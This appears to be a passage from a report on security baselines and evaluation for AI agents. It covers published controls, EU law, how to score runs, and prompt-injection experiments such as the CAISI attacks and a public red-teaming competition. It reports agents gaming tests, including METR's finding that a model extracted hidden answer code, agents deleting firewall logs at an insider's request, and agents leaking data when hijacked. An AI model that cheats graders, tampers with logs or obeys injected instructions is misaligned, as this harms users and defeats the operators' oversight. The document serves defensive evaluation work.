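| Isolation and network limits | Sandboxes and separate domains | — | Sandbox; outbound traffic denied by default | File, network and process controls | Sandbox and outbound traffic policy |
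| Approval of consequential actions | Human approval before high-impact actions | People involved when stakes rise | A person or a fixed rule, independent of the agent | Independent check | Confirmation, with doubts about its value |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | No write access to logs | Tamper-evident record | Integrity and completeness checks | Minimum records; tampering listed as a threat to test | Audit logs where appropriate |
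| Shutdown and recovery | Interruption and rollback | Revocation of access | Stop, revoke, and a fallback without agents | Stop and revoke separately; repair | User can take over or revoke permissions |
| Adversarial testing | Before and after deployment | — | Before release and after material changes | Malicious instructions and bad tool calls | Recommended; standard benchmarks lacking |
| Incident response | Tested procedures | — | Quarantine components; preserve evidence | Named responders and drills | Logs to support investigation |

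Least privilege appears in every column, as does some form of human or independent approval. The other items appear in nearly all the texts that cover the subject. The texts draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. OpenAI's guide cites NIST and OWASP, the Frontier Model Forum cites Willison and Meta, and the Australian guidance recommends OWASP's material for threat modelling. An item that appears in all five texts may rest on a single argument that all five groups found convincing. The design argument for limits outside the model is good, but none of the five texts includes a test of whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents.

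Similar entries in the table can also require very different amounts of work. On inventories, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent missing from the registry. Familusi and colleagues let an organisation set a threshold and treat an unregistered agent below it as an accepted risk. They expect the rule to partly enforce itself, because only registered agents receive credentials for valuable systems. The threshold seems more realistic in a company where any employee can create an agent in an afternoon, but it works only if the company first prevents unregistered agents from using their users' logins.

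Adversarial testing is a larger gap, as none of the five texts gives a pass mark. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". They still recommend testing, including drawing many responses from a model to see more of what it might do. Familusi and colleagues require "acceptable failure thresholds", but leave the organisation to choose them. A company could therefore set its threshold at 10% successful attacks, find that 8% succeed, and report that it had met the control.

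### Where the texts disagree

Published baselines differ most on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say a person should approve any high-impact action before the agent takes it, and that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. For the highest-stakes actions, they recommend that several agents and a person all agree.

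NIST's identity team is more doubtful. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, the team also warned in August 2026 of approval by reflex, comparing it with the way people get used to accepting login prompts on their phones. It added that relying heavily on approvals can weaken accountability, presumably because a recorded approval is then weak evidence of what the user understood. One alternative it mentions is a "flight plan", in which someone approves a range of actions in advance and software stops the agent if it leaves that range.

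The Frontier Model Forum also worries that some approval steps create an illusion of oversight, and notes that reviewing each output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. Familusi and colleagues would let agents run code freely inside a sandbox and would place checks where a change reaches other systems. They also accept a deterministic decision point in place of a person. These sources all want a check on a few serious actions, and none defends a prompt for every command. They disagree about how many actions count as serious. OpenAI's checklist includes contacting customers among its examples, which would cover every reply a support agent sends. Checking the recipient in software would make that workable, whereas human review of each message would mostly be impractical.

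The texts also differ on protecting logs. In an example from the Australian guidance, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Familusi and colleagues also want checks for gaps, because a digital signature can prove that one record is unchanged but cannot reveal that another is missing. OpenAI lists log tampering among the failures to test for but says more about what the records should contain. For a minimum baseline, removing the agent's write access takes little work and is easy to verify. Proving that no event is missing is much harder, because every tool and target system has to supply its part of the record.

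Publishers also disagree about using AI to supervise AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, and having multiple agents approve actions with moderate stakes. OpenAI's rule against relying on advisory checks alone is safer, since two agents that read the same hostile text, or run on the same model, may make the same mistake. The agencies also recommend overlapping layers of control, so they presumably do not intend the second agent to work alone, but a baseline that borrowed only that item would leave out the other layers.

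### Thirty-five controls and where to start

Familusi and colleagues published their draft in late July 2026, and Snyk took it to a panel at the Black Hat security conference soon afterwards. An audience member who had read it told the panel, in effect, that the draft was right but that she still didn't know where to start. Huszcza (2026), writing for Snyk in *The Agent Baseline*, accepts the complaint and says that a company treating the draft as a to-do list would never begin, because the work would look like a two-year programme.

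His answer is to order the controls by what the agent is for:

- For coding agents on developers' machines, a company should start with isolation and centrally defined limits on what the agent can reach. It should then record the agent's components, test the code it produces, and keep checking what it can actually access.
- For an internal agent that many employees share, the company should start with identity and task-limited authority, so that a request from one employee cannot use access that belongs to another.
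- For agents that deal with customers and transactions, it should start with the ability to stop the agent, quarantine a bad component and continue the work without it. It should also check irreversible outcomes before they become final.

Huszcza names 14 controls across the three cases, and no control appears in more than one case. This seems to count against a common minimum, since three companies could each follow his advice and share no controls after the first few months.

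The starting lists are less independent than they look. According to Familusi and colleagues, revoking an agent's authority requires following the delegation chain that the Authorize controls recorded, and quarantining a component requires the component map that the Discover controls produced. A company that began with Respond would soon need an identity for each agent and a list of its components. These look like good candidates for a common minimum because the later controls depend on them whatever the agent does.

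Docker's support agent belongs in the customer-facing group. Huszcza's ordering would let the company stop a leak, but would prevent one only if the company treated outgoing emails as irreversible and checked them before sending. The company would do better to start by restricting who the agent can email and which records it can access. Huszcza bases his ordering on judgement and conversations with practitioners, and cites no incident data.

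Huszcza also admits that the baseline has no maturity model, which would separate what a beginner should have in place from what an advanced organisation should. The same controls apply to a start-up and a global bank. CIS solved a similar problem in its general controls by marking 56 of 153 safeguards as essential for every organisation and adding the rest in two further groups. The Agent Baseline could do the same. The draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026, and Huszcza asked to hear about controls that cost more than the risk they remove.

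### Formal standards and certificates

Formal standards can set mandatory requirements, which most guidance lacks, but they cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, is roughly the AI counterpart of EN 303 645, which covers household devices. It is based on a British government code of practice and combines mandatory and recommended provisions for organisations that develop and operate AI systems. One provision applies the principle of least privilege by limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires. The international standard ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to AI systems and how to respond to them. It uses "should" rather than "shall", so it contains little that a certifier could test for compliance.

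AIUC-1 is unusual in offering a certificate specifically for agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance. An independent auditor examines the vendor's policies and safeguards, and testers attack the agent itself, repeating the tests at least every quarter. This should catch some changes in the agent between audits, though a certified agent may still differ for weeks from the version tested.

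The company has a reason to set demanding tests because it pays for failures, but it also has a reason to let customers pass because it wants its standard widely adopted. Published figures comparing insurance claims from certified and uncertified agents would help show which incentive has the stronger effect.

### Legal force in the European Union

Two EU laws make parts of this advice mandatory. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Prompt injection fits that description well. Articles 12 to 14 add duties on logging, transparency and human oversight. Several rows of the table therefore have legal counterparts for high-risk agents, although the Act states them as general goals and leaves the technical detail to standards.

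Deciding which agents are high-risk is difficult. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) points out that the EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. The Act regulates AI systems, which include agents, and classifies them mainly by what they are for. A recruitment agent that screens CVs is high-risk. A customer-service agent that searches order histories and issues refunds is mostly subject to transparency rules and data protection law, unless a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions.

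Docker's support agent could therefore have access to every customer record and remain outside Article 15, while an agent that only ranks job applicants falls within it. This scope makes sense for a law about people's rights, since an unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job. But it is a poor basis for allocating security controls, because it takes little account of the largest effect an agent can have. Data protection law would still apply to any leaked records, but it does not list controls for agents.

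According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Once these duties apply, companies will be able to rely on harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and accepted. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

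The relevant cybersecurity standard is prEN 18282, a draft being written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry, and they aimed to finish the delayed standards in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act itself that any standard for systems with tools will have to limit privileges outside the model. If so, the main design argument for agents would become part of EU compliance work. They also say that major surveys of attacks on agents, including OWASP's list, appeared too late for the drafting cycle. They quote a report by The Future Society, a policy group, which predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

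The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" on the EU market, including software. It requires manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings, control access to them, record relevant activity, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates. A duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began in September 2026, and most of the Act's duties start in December 2027. A firm that sells a packaged support agent would probably count as a manufacturer. A company that builds the same agent for its own use does not place a product on the market, so it could face different rules. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

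ETSI is writing 17 standards for particular kinds of product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The categories that Nannini and colleagues mention include operating systems, browsers, firewalls and routers, but not agents. An agent built into a browser might come under the browser standard, but that standard may barely cover what happens when the agent reads a hostile page and acts on it.

It can also be unclear which company is responsible when an agent is hijacked. When a company builds an agent on another firm's model, the AI Act regulates the model and the agent separately, each with its own provider, and a third organisation may deploy the agent. A hijacking could result from the model's failure to separate instructions from data, from overly broad permissions set by the agent's provider, or from a connection the deployer added later. Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026,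 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents that might settle such cases.

The AI Act treats a "substantial modification" after release differently from behaviour that the provider anticipated, and an agent that accumulates memory or gains new tools may become substantially modified without anyone noticing. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not currently satisfy the Act. They advise providers to begin by listing every external action the agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

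## How to score an agent's task as a success or a failure

None of the guidance described so far gives a pass mark for an agent's tests. A company that wanted one would probably start with the share of tasks the agent completes. For the support agent, that rate would count a run as a success even if the agent answered the customer and then emailed the customer database to a stranger. It would also treat all failures alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that some failures are harmless, such as an answer in the wrong format, while others delete a production database. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

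### Two questions about every run

A more useful score records separately whether the agent did the task and whether it stayed within its authority. The table shows the four possible results for a customer who asks when a parcel will arrive.

| | Stayed within its authority | Took an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Clean success: the agent sends the delivery date | Unsafe success: the agent sends the delivery date and also emails the customer database to an outsider |
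| Task not done | Contained failure: the agent cannot find the order and tells the customer so | Unsafe failure: the agent changes another customer's order and never answers the question |

Only clean successes should count towards a pass mark. Unsafe successes are the easiest result to miss, because the user got what they asked for, as in the Australian gym-booking case. Evaluators should report unsafe successes separately from ordinary failures, because a buyer who reads "92% success, 8% failure" can't tell whether the 8% were unanswered tickets or leaks.

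A grader can't score whether an agent stayed within its authority unless the operator has written down the agent's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the federal definition of a control incident, which covers breaches of "explicit or implicit policies". That definition is reasonable for investigating an incident, but two graders could easily disagree about an implicit policy. A test needs rules that a grader can apply, such as "the agent may read only the records of the customer who opened the ticket".

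The score should also record what caused an out-of-scope action. If a hidden instruction in an attachment caused the leak, the remedy may be to restrict recipients. If the agent leaked the data with no attacker involved, the operator has a control incident and needs to find out why the model did it. NIST, NSA and CISA also define a near-miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Suppose the support agent tries on its own initiative to open another customer's record and the database blocks the request. The system as a whole worked, but the model's attempt might succeed at a company with weaker access controls.

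Refusals need their own scoring rules. An agent should decline if a customer asks for somebody else's home address. The test's designers should mark such tickets in advance and score a refusal as a clean success. AgentHarm, a benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), measures whether an agent refuses malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud. An agent that refused every request would score perfectly on those tasks but be useless, so a test also needs enough ordinary tickets to show whether the agent refuses too often. Refusing an ordinary question about a parcel is a contained failure.

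Partial completion is harder to score because the score depends on the state the agent leaves behind. An agent that pays a refund without telling the customer has done most of the job, while one that cancels an order without creating the replacement has left the customer worse off. Evaluators can give partial credit for the task, but that credit should never offset actions the agent wasn't authorized to take.

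### Scores with and without an attacker

Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the benchmark that several of the defence comparisons above rely on. It simulates office software, a bank, a travel booking service and the messaging program Slack. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it has over 900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task. The attacker's text sits where outside data would naturally appear, for example in the body of an email. Researchers usually report three rates from such a test:

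- Task success without attack is the share of ordinary runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing the attacker's.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches their goal.

Suppose the support agent completes 900 of 1,000 ordinary tickets. The testers then add an injection to each of the 1,000 tickets. The agent answers the customer and ignores the attacker on 840 tickets, answers the customer but also leaks data on 30, leaks data without answering on 20, and does neither on 110. Task success without attack is 90%, utility under attack is 84% and the attack success rate is 5%. Counting every answered ticket as a success would give 87%, which would include the 30 tickets where the agent also leaked data.

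A defense can lower the attack success rate while making the agent much less useful. When Ma and colleagues put a filter called PIGuard in front of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, none of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent wasn't capable of carrying out the attacker's task. AgentDojo checked for this by also giving agents each attacker's task as an ordinary user request.

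The attack success rate also depends on whether testers count attempts or tickets. If they make ten attempts on each of 100 tickets and get one success on each of five tickets, they can report that 0.5% of attempts succeeded or that attacks succeeded on 5% of tickets. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will presumably prefer to report the lower one.

### Repeating the same task

If the support agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs in a row succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is almost 100%. Researchers often write "pass@k" for success in at least one of k runs and "pass^k" for success in all k.

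Counting a task as a success if at least one run succeeds suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep the one that works. A company whose support agent gives each customer one reply should instead measure how often all the runs succeed. An attacker needs only one success, so the rate at which at least one of k attempts succeeds is the better measure of exposure to attacks.

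An average success rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every ticket, while another always succeeds on nine kinds of ticket and always fails on a tenth, equally common kind. Both succeed 90% of the time on average. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen ticket eight times, the chance that all eight attempts succeed is 43% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The company can send the tenth kind of ticket to its staff, but it can't predict which attempts the first agent will fail.

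Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with an outcome consistency score. They run each task several times, score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and average the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half the runs succeed. The agent with one weak spot scores 1, and the agent with scattered failures scores 0.64.

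This score has to be read alongside the others, because an agent that leaks the database on every run gets a perfect score for consistency. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the number the Princeton team used, the agent with scattered failures would score about 0.71 on average, because a small sample tends to look more uniform than the agent is.

The team sorts its twelve metrics into four groups, which are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness includes the agent's accuracy when tools fail, divided by its normal accuracy. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Safety has two parts, compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no constraint. For harm severity, the team assigns a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to the worst violation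 in each task that had one, then subtracts the average weight from 1.

The harm score can mislead because it leaves out tasks without violations. An agent that commits one severe violation in 10,000 tasks scores 0 on harm, which is worse than the 0.75 for an agent that commits a minor violation in every task. The weights are also debatable, since they make one severe violation equal to four minor ones, and leaking every customer's record is surely more than four times as bad as a minor violation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that severity in agent settings is often heavy-tailed, with mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones.

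Princeton University's comment summarises the team's findings on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, based on more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well with real faults such as a timeout, yet could fail when someone merely reworded the request. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. It still seems sensible for a buyer to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

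### What a clean record can show

Suppose testers run the support agent 300 times, independently, and see no out-of-scope action. An agent that took one on 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of producing that result, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but it could be close to that. At a company that handles 2,000 tickets a day, a 1% rate would mean about 20 out-of-scope actions a day. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

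The runs also have to be independent. Running 30 tickets ten times each gives 300 runs, but if failures depend mostly on how a ticket is worded, the testers have sampled only 30 wordings. Even if no run fails, they can rule out only that more than about 10% of wordings cause failures. Selective reporting weakens the result further. A vendor whose agent fails on 1% of runs could privately run ten batches of 300 and have about a 40% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures to publish.

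Low attack success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An attacker can easily make that many attempts, for example by sending a company 100 support tickets.

Real attackers' attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overstate or understate their chance of success. If the agent reliably resists one wording, as probably happened with some attacks in NIST's 2025 hijacking test, sending that wording 100 times gains the attacker almost nothing. The operator might also notice the early attempts and block the sender. But an attacker who sees the agent's replies can reword each new attempt, so later attempts may do better than earlier ones. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it against every company that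 runs the same agent.

Attackers can also look for the weakest task. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded between 13.9% and 66.7% of the time on AgentDojo's banking tasks, depending on how much the user left for the agent to decide. An average over all tasks would understate the risk from someone who knows which tasks to target. The 63% figure is best treated as a warning about small percentages, because it can't predict a particular attacker's chances.

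### Three kinds of grader

All these rates depend on being able to tell whether a run succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous test. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader marks a run as a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these conditions into items that a test designer can check, and adds a third part on reporting.

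A final-state check is ordinary code that inspects the environment after the run, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. AgentDojo uses such checks. They don't depend on an unreliable model grader, and they always give the same final state the same score. But they catch only what their author thought to look for. A check on the support agent's outgoing email would miss data that left through an image link. It would also miss records the agent read but didn't need, since reading usually leaves the database unchanged. If a check looks only for forbidden changes, an agent that does nothing will pass.

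A trajectory check applies rules to the full record of the agent's steps. It can catch an unnecessary database query, or an agent that turns off a safeguard and later turns it back on. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the entire trajectory for this reason. But the check depends on a complete log, and a rule that requires a particular sequence of steps may fail an agent that completes the task another legitimate way.

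A model grader is a language model that reads the transcript and judges it. This is often the only affordable way to score something like a misleading reply. The Princeton researchers used one on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The grader compared each transcript with constraints such as correct payment amounts and identity checks, quoted the evidence for any violation and rated its severity. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

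Model graders can misread a transcript, and the attacker's text in the transcript of an attacked run might also influence them. Even a small error rate matters when the pass mark is strict. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of clean runs would report a violation rate of about 2% for a perfect agent, so it could not support a 1% limit unless people reviewed the flagged runs. If a grader misses one violation in five, 300 runs with no flagged violations rule out only violation rates above about 1.25%.

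Mistakes in the answer key can make an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. The Princeton team found that this happened in τ-bench, where some reference answers were wrong. When the team removed the known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

These methods work better together. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test of AI agents that try to improve published machine-learning results. The researchers found shortcuts in pilot runs and closed them. In the full test, a separate evaluation agent calculated each score using standard code, not the tested agent's own, on data the tested agent could not reach. Another agent, which the researchers had compared with human judgement, read each trajectory for signs of gaming. For the support agent, a sensible combination would be code to check emails and refunds, log rules to check access to records,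 and a model to grade the text of the replies, with people reviewing a sample of the model's decisions.

### How scoring rules changed two well-known results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

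| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though the model and the runs were the same. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

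The cheating runs were unsafe successes by the standards of a security baseline. Marking them as failures is reasonable if the aim is to measure ability, but it puts a model that broke into the grader in the same category as one that couldn't solve the task. A security test should report the number of cheating runs separately. It should also keep the wording of the instructions the same across runs, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR's estimate also depends on how well it detected cheating, because any cheating it missed was counted as a success. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

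Faulty tests can fail a correct solution, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model passes a problem if its code passes tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded specific details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

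The audit covered only problems that were difficult for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so bad tests may have caused much of the remaining gap to 100%.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so the models had been trained on those problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning shows that it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description left out.

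OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had asked three experts to review each candidate problem, so careful review before release doesn't guarantee a sound grader. A public set of prompt injections could also become contaminated if a developer trained a model on those exact attacks. The model could then pass the test while remaining vulnerable to slightly different ones.

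### NIST's drafts on measurement

NIST has published separate documents on how to run benchmarks and how to analyse the results. It released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, for both language models and agent systems. The practices are voluntary, and NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

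The Princeton researchers support the draft but want it to go further. They say it presents the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to report worst-case results and release transcripts, without which outsiders cannot check an agent's safety. The researchers are partly promoting their own framework, but the arithmetic behind repeated runs holds under any framework.

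Other official guidance has the same gap. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes adversarial testing and agent evaluations. The document says many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft, for topics such as harness and sandbox design.

NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistics, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (expected performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's designers could have picked other questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. A buyer of the support agent needs generalized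 accuracy because next month's customers will not send the same tickets that were in the test.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent on each question but differed more from one question to the next. On problems about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. The table results resemble the support agent with one weak spot, and the fallacy results resemble the support agent with scattered failures.

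The method relies on more assumptions than a simple average does. NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, with no tools or attackers. Generalized accuracy also assumes that future questions will resemble the ones in the test. Customers' tickets probably will, but attackers will deliberately write tickets that don't. NIST lists distinguishing best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability as an open research question.

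Two later drafts are less directly relevant. NIST's AI 200-2, announced in August 2026, is a framework for testing many kinds of AI, including agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is about how much AI improves what people can do, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### What a pass mark has to specify

A claim that "fewer than 1% of attacks succeed" means little unless the standard behind it has fixed at least five things:

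- The task set should include ordinary tickets, tickets that the agent ought to refuse and tickets that carry attacks, in stated proportions. The tester should keep some of them secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST began testing models on sequestered data in July 2026. The programme started with models that handle images and text, but the same approach could work for agents.
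- The standard should define the attacker's effort, including how many attempts the attacker gets per task, whether they can see the agent's replies and reword the attack, and what they know about the defences.
- It should set the number of runs together with the number of failures allowed. To show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 independent runs with no failures, or about 470 with one. The vendor should register the test in advance and report every batch.
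- It should describe the grader, its error rate against human reviewers, and how it scores refusals, partial completion, blocked attempts and cheating.
- It should say which changes require a new test. A new model should trigger the full test, since the Princeton results suggest that a more capable model may be no more reliable than the one it replaces. A small change to a prompt might need only a shorter test, unless it also gives the agent new permissions.

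The pass mark should depend on how much harm a failure would cause. The Princeton researchers cite aviation, where regulators set reliability targets according to the consequences of failure. A support agent that leaves 10% of tickets to human staff may be acceptable, but one that sends 1% of its refunds to the wrong person probably isn't. For the worst outcomes, testing alone becomes impractical. Showing that an agent leaks the whole database in fewer than one run in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a leak, and the company would have to repeat them after changing the model. It would take much less work to limit each session's database access to one customer's records and test that the limit works.

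## Experiments on hijacked agents and agents that exceed their task

Experiments have shown that attackers can sometimes steer even a well-trained agent, and the case for limits outside the model depends on this finding. It is much harder to say how often attackers succeed, because the rate depends on their skill, patience and knowledge of the target. Researchers have also recorded agents exceeding their task with no attacker involved, and those rates seem to depend even more on the design of the test.

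### New attacks on an old model

The best-known early result dates from January 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published tests of an agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the time, this was one of the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to develop new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time.

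The team wrote the new attacks using some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured their success on tasks it had held back, so the 81% does not come from tuning an attack to one particular task. The attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel service and Slack workspace. A real attacker may therefore need to know little about the company that runs the agent.

CAISI's attack success rates (57% on one try, 80% over 25) are averages over five attacks that differ greatly in potential harm. They range from making the agent send a harmless email to a stranger to making it steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was highly damaging and often successful, while large-scale data theft succeeded much less often. A pass mark based on the average would let a vendor make up for a dangerous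 weakness by resisting harmless attacks.

### A public competition with 13 models

CAISI tested one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger exercise, a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for shares of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI helped analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once.

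Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and let the participant write one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Ordinary code checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model graded the message. Participants could experiment freely before submitting an attack for judging, and the success rate counts every experiment as an attempt.

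Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the range of scores is now more useful than the individual scores.

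Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. They found one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The published rates exclude attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but then revealed it. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate, and robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. If the support agent emails out the customer database and then mentions it, the company can respond sooner, but the data has still leaked. A baseline should therefore count the harmful action whether or not the agent hides it.

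After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor that tests its agent with attacks collected from weak models will therefore overestimate the agent's security. One family of nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios (including four from a warm-up round).

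The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, but this seems too strong. The attempts include beginners' efforts and first drafts, which pull the rate down, and a skilled attacker with more than three weeks could well do better. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

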